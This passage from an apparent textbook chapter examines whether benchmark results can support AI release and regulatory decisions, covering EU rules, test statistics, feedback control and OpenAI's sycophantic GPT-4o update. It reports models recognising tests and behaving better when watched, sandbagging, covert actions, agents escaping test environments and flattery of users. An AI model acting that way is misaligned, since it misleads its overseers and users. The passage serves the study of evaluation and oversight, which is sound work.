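The logical point is nearly obvious, since two true findings don't together support just any conclusion. Kane's approach can already accommodate the assumptions that connect one study to the next, and Kane warns that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link.

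But looking for the weakest link wouldn't have helped in the example of the two systems, because the draft defect rates and the 90% were exactly right. The mistake was using an average where the formula requires a separate figure for each system, and writing out the formula reveals this. The principle is unremarkable as a theorem, but it is useful because it prompts us to look for the missing quantity.

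A better objection is that whether two studies never meet, or meet without combining, depends on how finely we describe them. If the firm had recorded "omitted authority" and "invented citation" as separate outcomes, it would have seen at once that a single catch rate for "defects" didn't match. Reynolds accepts this. He treats the five fields as a minimum and added detail as a legitimate repair, because it lets a clerk comparing two records find a problem that only an expert would otherwise notice.

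The distinction still matters for what the firm does next. If nobody has studied omissions, the firm needs new observations. If the review team recorded each defect's type, the firm can work out the true rates of 4% and 1% from the existing data, but it can't do so if the team kept only the total of 45 out of 50.

Finer descriptions, however, leave fewer cases in each category, which makes estimates less precise. The lawyers caught five of ten omissions, and the 95% interval for that catch rate runs from about 19% to 81%. The high scorer's eight omissions could therefore leave about 1.5 to 6.5 defects per hundred memos, without counting the uncertainty in the eight. Splitting omissions further, by court or by area of law, would soon leave one or two cases in each group. At that point, the firm would do better to have its lawyers review a few hundred memos from each system and count the defects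 that remain.

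## Can a benchmark result support a regulatory or release decision?

Unlike the defects in a law firm's memos, which its lawyers can count, the risk of a biological attack can't be measured by releasing a model and waiting. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide beforehand, largely from tests, and EU law and companies' own policies now make those tests part of the decision.

### What EU law asks of a test

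The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The main duty, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, is to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and to document adversarial testing. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and adds that the Commission can evaluate models itself and restrict access to them.

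So far the Commission's AI Office has mainly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) adds that the Commission asked providers how they use outside experts to test their models. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments.

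A voluntary code fills in the details. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a provider that signs agrees to:

1. Define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
2. Evaluate the model, for example with benchmarks, red-teaming or studies of how much it helps people with a dangerous task.
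3. Estimate the probability and severity of harm, either as numbers or as a word such as "moderate".
4. Allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that attackers get round.
5. Go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable.

A benchmark score belongs to the second step, and the provider needs judgement to get from there to the fifth. The provider must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions are close to a list of defeaters.

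Under the Code's glossary, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a rigorous evaluation should have three qualities. Reproducibility means consistent results under the same conditions, which covers part of reliability. External validity means that the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, which is a claim about projection. Internal validity means that the results are accurate in the test setting. The glossary has no entry for construct validity, though it mentions controlling for confounding variables. A provider could therefore report accurate, repeatable scores on a "bioweapons" test that mostly measures textbook biology, and an assessor would have to argue that the misleading label is a methodological flaw.

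Under one part of the Code, benchmark scores can also reduce the amount of testing. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia entry, describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the case for that status. Equal scores give little support to this projection from one model to another if the models come from different lineages and the benchmark works differently for each.

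From December 2027, EU law will require high-risk AI systems used in the administration of justice to have "appropriate accuracy", which nobody can yet measure. Finck (2026) argues in *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law* that this requirement can't have any practical content until somebody builds a benchmark for the kind of legal reasoning courts do.

### A release based on "cannot rule out"

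Developers also set their own thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that were in force in late 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, but its release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how test results, judgement and precaution can each contribute to a decision.

The policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic ran several tests for this ability. In one, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

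That ratio is a test result, but experts have to judge whether it amounts to "significant" help. No test covered the long process of turning a good written plan into a working weapon. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It released the model with the stronger safeguards and called the step precautionary and provisional. The decision to release it also depended on a judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable with those safeguards in place.

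The phrase "cannot rule out" reflects how such tests work. A model that fails easy virology questions even at its best probably can't guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure, but passing them doesn't show that it can. So a low score can be good evidence that a capability is missing, while a high score mostly removes that evidence. Anthropic added safeguards because it had lost a reason to be confident that the model lacked the capability, and it didn't need to show that the model was dangerous.

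Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, as authoritative about the testing protocol the developer says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another.

### What 194,955 questions cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined whether a provider could meet its EU duties with the benchmarks that developers usually report. It used a language model to match each of the 194,955 questions in six of these benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code of Practice lists as sources of risk.

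| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Offensive cyber capability | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
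| Operating autonomously | 5 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The figures people usually quote, 61.6% and 31.2%, are averages that give each benchmark equal weight. The columns don't add up to 100% because a question can belong to more than one category.

The zeros are more convincing than the large percentages. Of the questions matched to hallucination, 88,648 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because *Bench-2-CoP* counts a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, a rule that would make almost any quiz a test for hallucination. The corpus also contains 115,700 MMLU questions, about eight times as many as the test itself, apparently because it includes a large set of training questions distributed with the test. Removing these training questions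 would change the percentages but not the zeros.

The language model could have missed a few relevant questions. Its kappa with human experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, but the experts labelled only 597 questions, too few to show how well the model finds very rare types. Still, exam questions and puzzles are unlikely to test self-replication.

The result covers only the six benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* chose them because developers often cite them in public, and it acknowledges that companies also commission specialised tests, often in confidence. *Measurement Without Validity* repeats the finding but extends the zeros to "the entire public benchmark corpus", which the study didn't examine. The study gives good support for the narrower conclusion that a provider can't use scores on these six benchmarks to show that it has assessed the risk of losing control of a model.

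Adding more benchmarks won't help much if they have the faults that critics describe. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. Their criticisms, which the review groups under nine headings, include poor dataset documentation, weak construct validity and gaming of results. Some of the work it cites found that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

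Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critique, followed citations to and from it, and kept papers mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. The review is therefore a good catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show what share of benchmarks has each fault. It advises policy makers to examine benchmarks as closely as the models tested on them.

### Two hundred tests without a failure

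Suppose the developer in the refusal example trains a new model, and it refuses all 200 harmful requests. The formula that limited the share of exceptions among lineages also gives a 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate p after n independent tests without a failure. It is the value of p at which the chance of such a clean run, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 tests this gives 1.49%, and 3/n is a good approximation for any large n. A perfect score on 200 requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about one in 67. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

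If a model receives a million harmful requests a month, a failure rate of 1.5% means 15,000 harmful answers, and a rate of 0.01% means 100. Even 100 may be too many, depending on what the answers contain.

Making 30,000 requests independent is much harder than generating them. If they came from the 50 templates in the earlier example, with the same correlation within each template, they would provide only as much information as about 100 independent requests, and the bound would be 3%. The developer can't estimate that correlation from a run without failures, because every result is the same, so she has to estimate it from other models or from a harder test. And if her judge overlooks harmful answers, the run may show no failures only because the judge missed them.

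Even a perfectly run test of 30,000 requests would give a bound only for the population those requests came from, such as last year's user requests, not for new kinds of attack.

### Safe, or safe when tested?

All 200 requests were also part of a test, a shared property that the developer may have overlooked. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model can recognize tests, her results fit equally well with the model refusing harmful requests in general and with it refusing them when it thinks it is being tested.

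As with green and grue, more requests of the same kind can't show which of the two hypotheses is right. But the rival here is more worrying than grue because it has a plausible cause. Developers train models partly on situations that look like tests, so good behaviour could come to depend on a situation looking like a test.

The bound can be wrong even if the model recognizes only some of the tests. Suppose it recognizes 90% of them and never fails those, but fails on 5% of the requests it takes to be real. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.5%, and it has a 37% chance of passing all 200 tests. If it does, the developer would report an upper bound of 1.5%, while users whose requests never look like tests would see a failure rate of 5%.

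In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify each one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people. Models from 2025 could therefore often recognize a test when asked, but the result doesn't show that they consider the question unprompted or behave differently as a result.

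In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information. For one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests, and the researchers couldn't determine exactly how much.

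Applying this to refusals or to newer models would be another projection. Ulurmak and Kurban call for claims about evaluation awareness to include the conditions, the denominator and the scoring procedure. For example, "The model knew it was being tested in 10% of cases" could refer to all its responses or only to those in which it wrote out its reasoning. A model may also recognize a test without writing that it does.

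A model could also do badly on purpose. Eriksson and colleagues mention research showing that developers can make a model underperform on chosen tests, which is known as sandbagging. A low score on a test of dangerous capability would then be falsely reassuring. The Code's glossary treats sandbagging as a form of deception if a model does it after detecting an evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the corresponding duty on providers to use methods that minimise both deception and under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out what a model can do. These methods include giving the model tools, more computing time and further training.

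To find out whether the model is safe or only safe when tested, the developer needs cases that it does not identify as tests. She could rebuild her tests from users' actual conversations and check whether the model can still distinguish them from real use. She could also score a random sample of responses after release, but any harmful answers would already have reached users, so this is a poor way to study failures that are unacceptable even once.

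### A score can't set the acceptable risk

Even if the developer overcomes all these problems and knows that the failure rate is one in 10,000, she can't tell from that number alone whether to release the model, because the decision also depends on how harmful the failures are. Hardly anyone would object to that rate if the failures were rude limericks, but it would be terrible if they were working instructions for a nerve agent.

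A simple rule shows where values come in. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous without extra safeguards, H the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

Tests provide evidence about p, but they can't determine how many lost sales or chemistry teachers refused help would be acceptable for a given reduction in the risk of mass death. Two people can agree on p and disagree about release because they put different values on H and C. The people who would be harmed are also mostly not the people the safeguards would burden, so a developer that sets C / H by itself is deciding partly on other people's behalf.

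*Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* describes COMPL-AI, which matches the Act's requirements to existing and new benchmarks and produces an overall score. The paper proposes no threshold for compliance, and the scores only compare one model with another. Ranking third out of ten doesn't establish whether a model is safe enough.

Under the Code, each provider must set its own criteria for acceptable risk at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and must justify them. This deadline prevents some after-the-fact excuses, but a provider may already have seen most of its test results by then. Writing the criteria down before testing begins would be a better safeguard, for the same reason Reynolds wants claims written down before the evidence comes in.

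### When an imperfect test is good enough

Regulators and developers have reason to consider benchmark results even before the benchmarks' flaws are fixed. A result from a weak test can justify precaution, because precaution doesn't require proof of danger.

Suppose safeguards are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1%. A test flags 70% of dangerous models but also 20% of harmless ones, so it makes many errors of both kinds.

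| Probability of danger before the test | Result | Probability afterwards | Safeguards worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Flagged | 1.7% | Yes |
| 5% | Not flagged | 1.9% | Yes |

In the first case, a flag from a mediocre test is enough to justify safeguards on a model that didn't seem to need them. In the second, a clean result from the same test, with the same error rates, isn't enough to justify removing safeguards from a model that did seem to need them. A regulator can therefore consistently accept the first decision and reject the second, although a developer may object that the regulator only accepts unfavorable results.

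Imperfect tests are also useful for screening. Under the Code, providers run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points throughout a model's life, and the results can lead to a fuller assessment. A screening test may raise many false alarms if the follow-up takes little effort, but it must rarely miss a dangerous model. The 70% test would be a poor screen because it misses three dangerous models in ten.

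The more burdensome a precaution is, the harder it is to justify. In the first row of the table, the flagged model still has a better than 98% chance of being harmless. If the precaution is another week of expert testing, most people would accept that many false alarms. If it means withholding a model that hospitals would use to diagnose patients, the developer has to include the harm to those patients in C, and a test this weak may no longer justify the precaution.

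## Does anything correct the behaviour when it drifts?

A refusal rate that is still 96% after a year of updates doesn't show whether someone has been correcting drops in the rate or the updates never caused any.

Two rooms can stay equally warm even though only one has a way to correct its temperature. One has a thermostat set to 20°C, and the other is above a bakery whose ovens happen to keep it at about 20°C. A month of ordinary temperature readings might not distinguish them. But in a cold spell the thermostat will turn the heating up, while nothing will make the bakery's ovens run hotter.

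Feedback-sensitive control has four parts:

- The reference state is the condition to maintain, such as 20°C or a 96% refusal rate.
- The sensor registers departures from that state, as a thermometer or a repeated benchmark does.
- The correction moves the behaviour back towards the reference state.
- The delay is the time between a departure and its correction.

Some delay is unavoidable, but a long one can make a correction useless or even harmful.

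### Property clusters and corrective control

This working definition is narrower than the idea behind it, Boyd's "homeostatic property clusters", in which a mechanism keeps properties together. Boyd was answering a challenge he found in Ian Hacking's work, that people rather than nature decide what belongs to a category with fuzzy edges. As Onishi and Serpico explain, he replied that the mechanism gives even a fuzzy category a natural basis.

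Such a mechanism can keep properties together without measuring or correcting anything, although control like a thermostat's is one way of keeping them together. Robins, for example, resemble each other largely because they interbreed and share ancestors, and nothing compares an unusual robin with a standard one.

In October 2025, Reynolds treated general intelligence as a cluster of this kind, and his three indices of its stability each run from 0 to 1:

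- For persistence, the evaluator measures ten abilities, then measures them again after a delay of up to a week, with fewer tools or with reworded questions. The index depends on the correlation between the two profiles. If every score halves, the correlation stays perfect, so she has to report the change in level separately.
- For durable learning, she teaches the system new material and tests it in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later.
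- For error correction, she gives the system several attempts at a hard task, with feedback after each.

The error-correction index is the closest to control:

index = (e₁ − e_K) / e₁ × (1 − B)

Here e₁ and e_K are the error rates on the first and last attempts, and B is the share of all movement in the error rate that was upward. If the error rates on five successive attempts are 80%, 40%, 70%, 30% and 20%, the improvement is 0.75, B is 30/120, and the index is 0.56.

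A high index may come more from the evaluator than from the system. A system that guesses on four-option questions, and is told "incorrect, try again" after each miss, can work through the options. Its error rates would be 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, giving a perfect index of 1. The evaluator acts as the sensor, and in ordinary use there will be no evaluator to tell the system that it is wrong. Reynolds also allows a version in which the system only reviews its own answer, which avoids this problem. His figures for all three indices are illustrative. He predicts that systems with similar ordinary scores but clearly different stability will perform differently in deployment within six months, and accepts that identical performance would count against his account.

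By August 2026, Reynolds had moved the focus from the model to the "arrangement", his term for the model together with any records, tools, checkers and reviewers that can affect the task. The five features he requires for corrective control fit the four parts fairly well.

| Feature | In the refusal example | Part of the working definition |
|---|---|---|
| Target access | Evidence of new failures reaches whoever checks | Sensor |
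| Detectability | The checker can compare it with a standard | Sensor and reference state |
| Independence | The checker doesn't simply repeat the model's mistakes | Sensor |
| Attribution | The report is specific enough to act on | Correction |
| Effective uptake | Someone makes a change that helps, in time | Correction and delay |

Corrective control needs at least a little of each feature, all along one connected path. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer whose separate monitor correctly warns of drift, while the people in charge ignore every warning. Four features are present, but the arrangement has no corrective control. A dashboard of refusal rates that nobody reads would fail in the same way.

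### What a single score can't show

The effect of a correction is easy to calculate. Let e(t) be the loss in refusal rate after t updates, in points below 96%. Each update costs d points, and before the next one the developer repairs a share k of the existing loss:

e(t+1) = (1 − k)e(t) + d

If each update lowers the refusal rate by 2 points and nobody repairs anything (k = 0), ten updates lower it by 20 points, to 76%. If the developer repairs half of the accumulated loss after each update (k = 0.5), the loss just before each repair is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4 points. In general, when k is above 0, this loss approaches d/k, where d is the number of points lost per update. Even if the developer repairs the whole loss each time (k = 1), the rate is still 2 points lower between each update and its repair.

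Delay can make a strong correction unstable. If the developer bases each repair on the loss she measured one update earlier, the formula becomes e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1) + d. With k = 1, the loss then cycles repeatedly through 2, 4, 4, 2, 0, 0. With k = 0.5, it rises to 5 before settling at 4, so the gentler correction works better when the data are old.

A single score doesn't determine k. A refusal rate of 92% could mean that the developer has been repairing half of the loss for years, or that she has repaired nothing and there have been only two updates. A flat series of scores doesn't determine k either, because the rate would also stay at 92% if an early update had lowered it by 4 points and all the later ones had been harmless.

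A disturbance test can distinguish these cases. The developer adds a known loss of s points and compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. The damage from ordinary updates is the same in both series and cancels out, which leaves a difference after n updates of

s × (1 − k)ⁿ

An added loss of 10 points would shrink to 5 and then 2.5 if k is 0.5, but would stay at 10 if k is 0.

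To find this out, the developer can put a deliberately weakened build into the release process, without warning the staff who run it, and see whether anyone stops it and how long they take. Nobody should run this test on a model that people are using. With 200 independent requests and a rate near 90%, the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points. The developer would probably notice a 10-point loss, but she couldn't reliably detect a 2-point loss or estimate k precisely. A real process may also have no single k, because people often repair large losses and ignore small ones.

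### Where a correction could happen

A model may catch its own mistakes while it is answering. The sensor is then the model's own review, so whatever caused a mistake may also keep the review from detecting it. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) compared three sets of instructions for gpt-4.1-mini on 532 yes-or-no factual questions.

| Instructions | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Confidently wrong, of all questions |
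|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 100% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| May abstain if the question is too vague | 42.7% | 74.4% | 2.8% |
| Must criticize its own judgement and may abstain | 57.1% | 67.4% | 6.4% |

Self-criticism removed most of the confident errors, mainly by making the model answer less often. Its correct answers also fell, from 63.9% of all questions to 38.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a missing answer matters, and Okutomi found that the advantage reversed when the penalty for abstaining was high.

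An evaluator could test for this kind of correction in refusals by writing the first half of a harmful answer into the model's side of a conversation and seeing whether the model stops. She would also need to try harmless half-answers, because a model that abandons every answer would pass the first test. Reynolds asks for both the rate of appropriate repairs when something is wrong and the rate of needless interventions. He also points out that a correction made in a conversation normally lasts only for that conversation. The next user gets the uncorrected model unless the software stores the correction and reloads it.

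Software or people around the model can check its output before it takes effect. Reynolds describes a coding agent from Anthropic in which a separate classifier reviews each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as destructive or irreversible. Anthropic later gave the classifier more information about the agent's working environment, but didn't measure whether this made the classifier's errors less like the agent's.

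That overlap can matter more than the checker's overall accuracy. In the refusal example, the model helps with eight of 200 harmful requests. Suppose a filter catches 190 of the 200, or 95%. If its ten misses are unrelated to the model's, it will miss an average of only 0.4 of the eight. If gentle wording causes both to fail and six of the filter's ten misses are among those eight requests, six harmful answers will get through. The filter's accuracy is 95% in both cases, so the developer has to measure how often it fails on the requests that the model also fails on. Reynolds suggests comparing a checker from the model's own lineage with a separately trained one, while matching their accuracy and the information they receive.

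A checker also can't correct errors it doesn't check for. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes a loop for questions about cause and effect, in which a judge reads the model's reasoning and answer but has no answer key. If the answer contradicts the reasoning, or merely adopts the user's suggestion, the judge rejects it and the model tries again under stricter instructions. The loop helped GPT-5.2, which had hedged on 92% of counterfactual questions without it. It didn't help GPT-3.5, which failed to produce coherent reasoning even after repeated attempts. Chang notes that a model that reasons incorrectly but consistently will pass the judge's check.

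During development, developers usually correct drift by running a regression test, which repeats old cases on each new build, and then training further or returning to the previous build if the new one fails. Whether this catches slow drift depends on which build the new one is compared with. If the developer blocks a build only when it scores more than 3 points below the last one, a loss of 2 points per update will never be blocked, and ten updates will lower the score by 20 points. If she applies the same tolerance to the original score of 96%, the second update will be blocked.

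A log of builds that the test has blocked shows the process can work, but it omits the bad builds that got through. The weakened build from the disturbance test is better evidence, because the developer knows what the staff should have found. Training is also a control loop while it lasts. Reynolds notes that a program that checks a model's answers during training can correct only the kinds of answer it covers, and only while it is running. Training a model to refuse therefore doesn't mean anything will restore its refusals if they weaken later.

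### A loop can regulate the wrong thing

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A development loop is especially prone to this because the developer changes the model in response to its score. If the developer trains the model on the eight requests it failed until it refuses them all, the score will reach 100%, but the model may still help with every other harmful request of the same kind.

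The loop can go wrong even if she never looks at the requests. *Ecosystem*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook, describes how a developer can fit a model to a hidden test by repeatedly submitting versions and reacting to the scores. Suppose she tries 20 changes that leave the true refusal rate at 96% but vary which requests get through, and keeps the version with the best score. By luck alone, that version will let through only three or four of the 200 requests on average, so the recorded rate will rise to about 98%. Its refusal rate on fresh requests would still be about 96%.

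A feedback loop may also work perfectly but have had the wrong target from the start. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers. Reynolds observes that raters' approval is a fact like any other, and a model can track it accurately while its answers become less accurate. He describes sycophancy as a clear case of this.

A biased sensor can hold behaviour steady at the wrong level. Let the judge that measures refusals overlook b points of the loss, so that the developer repairs a share of only what it reports:

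e(t+1) = e(t) − k(e(t) − b) + d

The loss now settles at b + d/k. With b = 10, d = 2 and k = 0.5, the true loss is 14 points, but the developer sees a loss of 4. A disturbance test wouldn't expose the bias, because an added loss would still shrink by half at each update. To find it, she would need people to mark the responses carefully.

Okutomi applies a similar idea to individual answers, under the name "stable miscalibration". Okutomi tested the common assumption that a small disturbance will reveal a model's confident errors. The test added slight random noise to the numerical form of each question in three small open-weight models and measured how far each model's internal state moved. On average, the state moved 2.2%, 6.1% and 0.4% more for confidently wrong answers than for confidently correct ones. The difference was reliably below 10% for two of the models, but could have been as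 high as 13% for the other.

Stability under this kind of noise is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct. The experiment didn't show that the errors would persist under other disturbances, such as a contrary document. Okutomi presents the proposed explanations for the stability as possibilities that need further tests.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

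The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations contributed in some cases. OpenAI made this assessment early and did not publish measurements that would separate the causes.

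Before the release, OpenAI had four chances to notice:

- Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The user trial was a poor check on the training because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that it had just added to the training. If users rate flattery highly, those ratings will reinforce it in training and then count in its favour in the trial. The testers' impressions were more independent, and the testers did notice a problem, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.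 In Reynolds's terms, the testers' warning had no effective uptake.

OpenAI corrected the model's behaviour after releasing it. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick remedy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. The feedback loop worked, with a delay of three to four days, but it relied on exposing users to the fault in order to detect it.

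When an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. This is better evidence of control than a good score would be, because the behaviour deteriorated and OpenAI reversed the change. But the change was large and many people noticed it, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI would catch a loss of 2 points per update. Restoring the previous version also didn't necessarily remove the problem. OpenAI describes that version as more balanced, but had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

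The promised remedies address different parts of the loop. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promises there to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would still measure whether users are pleased, and people can stay pleased with bad advice for years. In its later, longer account, OpenAI promises to test for sycophancy before release, which would add a sensor for the behaviour itself. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, which would make a warning like the testers' harder to overrule.

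### Is control only an explanation of projectibility?

One could object that control is one of the reasons a projection is warranted, rather than a separate property. For example, we expect the room with the thermostat to still be warm tomorrow because it has a thermostat.

Control often gives a reason to project a result to new cases, but a projection can be warranted without it. If a company keeps a model build frozen, with the same settings and surrounding software, the model's refusal rate on new requests of the kind already tested should stay much the same, even if no one monitors or repairs anything. The lack of correction matters when somebody publishes a wording that gets past the model, because the wording will then keep working.

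Control can also fail to support the projection someone wants to make. If the developer reruns 200 English requests after each update and fixes the model whenever it stops refusing one, she has control over refusals to requests like those. But an update could halve the refusal rate in Welsh without changing her results, so this control gives a school in Cardiff no reason to expect refusals in Welsh.

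The objection is right that a claim about future control is itself a projection. The developer has seen her process stop one weakened build and infers that it would stop others. As with any projection, she has to consider untested cases, such as whether the process would catch a smaller loss or still work after the engineer who runs it leaves. But her inference is about what the people and software around the model would do after a failure, so more tests of the model's refusals can't support it.

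Reynolds argues that to be worth keeping as a separate idea, corrective control should help people predict which systems will repair their errors and choose a remedy when one is needed. The remedy might be a better source of information, a more independent checker or a rule that forces someone to act on warnings. One of the simulations he built to test his method shows how the idea could help with prediction but not with choosing a remedy. He hasn't yet shown that it helps with either in real systems.

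## Can a claim have some of the four properties without the others?

The table gives four versions of the refusal claim, each lacking a different property. All the figures are constructed.

| Variant | Results | Missing property | What exposes the fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Single runs score from 78% to 98%, but their long-run average of 90% matches careful human marking | Reliability, for a single run | Having the judge score the same stored responses again | Average many runs, or replace the judge |
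| B | The model refuses 96% of harmful requests and 70% of harmless lookalikes | Construct validity, if the label is "recognizes harm" | Harmless lookalikes | Change the label, or retrain the model and test it on new lookalikes |
| C | On tested templates, the model refuses 96% of harmful requests and 4% of lookalikes. In a new family of templates, it refuses 61% of harmful requests | Projectibility, for new families | A whole family kept out of development | Narrow the claim, or retrain the model and test it on another new family |
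| D | The current build passes all three checks. Its successor refuses only 80% of harmful requests, and nobody finds out | Feedback-sensitive control | Putting a weakened build through the release process | Retest every build, and let someone block a bad one |

The repairs aren't interchangeable. Variant B's model would still refuse 70% of the lookalikes after a thousand more runs, and adding new template families wouldn't make variant A's judge more consistent.

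Variant A's judge must be stricter in some runs than in others. If its mistakes on the 200 responses were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 2.1 percentage points, and a score of 78% would almost never occur. Rescoring stored responses shows that the variation comes from the judge, because the model's answers stay the same.

Variant D lacked control even before the successor arrived. Reynolds treats corrective control as a capacity, which a nearly faultless system may rarely need to use. The release process would have been just as poor if the successor had happened to refuse 96% of harmful requests.

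### How unreliability limits a correlation

Evidence for construct validity often takes the form of a correlation, for example between two refusal benchmarks across many models. Unreliable scores put a ceiling on that correlation. In classical test theory, each observed score is a true score plus an error, so for two tests

X = T₁ + E₁ and Y = T₂ + E₂

The ceiling follows in three steps:

1. The theory assumes that errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The covariance of X and Y is therefore just the covariance of T₁ and T₂.
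2. To get the observed correlation, we divide this covariance by the standard deviations of X and Y. To get the correlation between true scores, we divide it by the standard deviations of T₁ and T₂, which are smaller.
3. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, so the ratio of their standard deviations is the square root of the reliability.

Together these give

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

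No correlation can exceed 1. If the reliabilities are 0.81 and 0.64, the observed correlation therefore can't exceed 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, even if the two tests measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.36 would correspond to one of 0.50 between the true scores, so an evaluator who ignored the ceiling would think the tests had less in common than they do. (In a small sample, the observed correlation can still exceed 0.72 by luck.)

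The ceiling doesn't hold if the tests share errors. With these reliabilities, the errors have standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.60 when each test's scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors were perfectly correlated, they would add 0.26 to the observed correlation. Two tests with unrelated true scores would then correlate at 0.26, and two tests of the same thing would correlate at 0.98. A shared LLM judge could introduce shared errors, which may explain some of the agreement that Desai and colleagues found between benchmarks.

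Averaging several runs raises the ceiling if their errors are independent. Averaging four runs of the less reliable test would cut its error variance from 0.36 to 0.09 and raise its reliability to 0.64/0.73, or 0.88. The ceiling would rise from 0.72 to 0.84.

Averaging works for variant A for the same reason. If a single run has a standard deviation of about 5 points, the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point. That average is a sound measure of the refusal rate even though no single run is. But averaging can't remove a mistake that the judge makes in every run.

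### Predicting without measuring

Variant B's score is a poor measure of whether the model recognizes harm, but it may still predict refusals well. If next month's harmful requests are as bluntly worded as the tested ones, the model will probably refuse about 96% of them, because they will still contain the alarming words that trigger its refusals.

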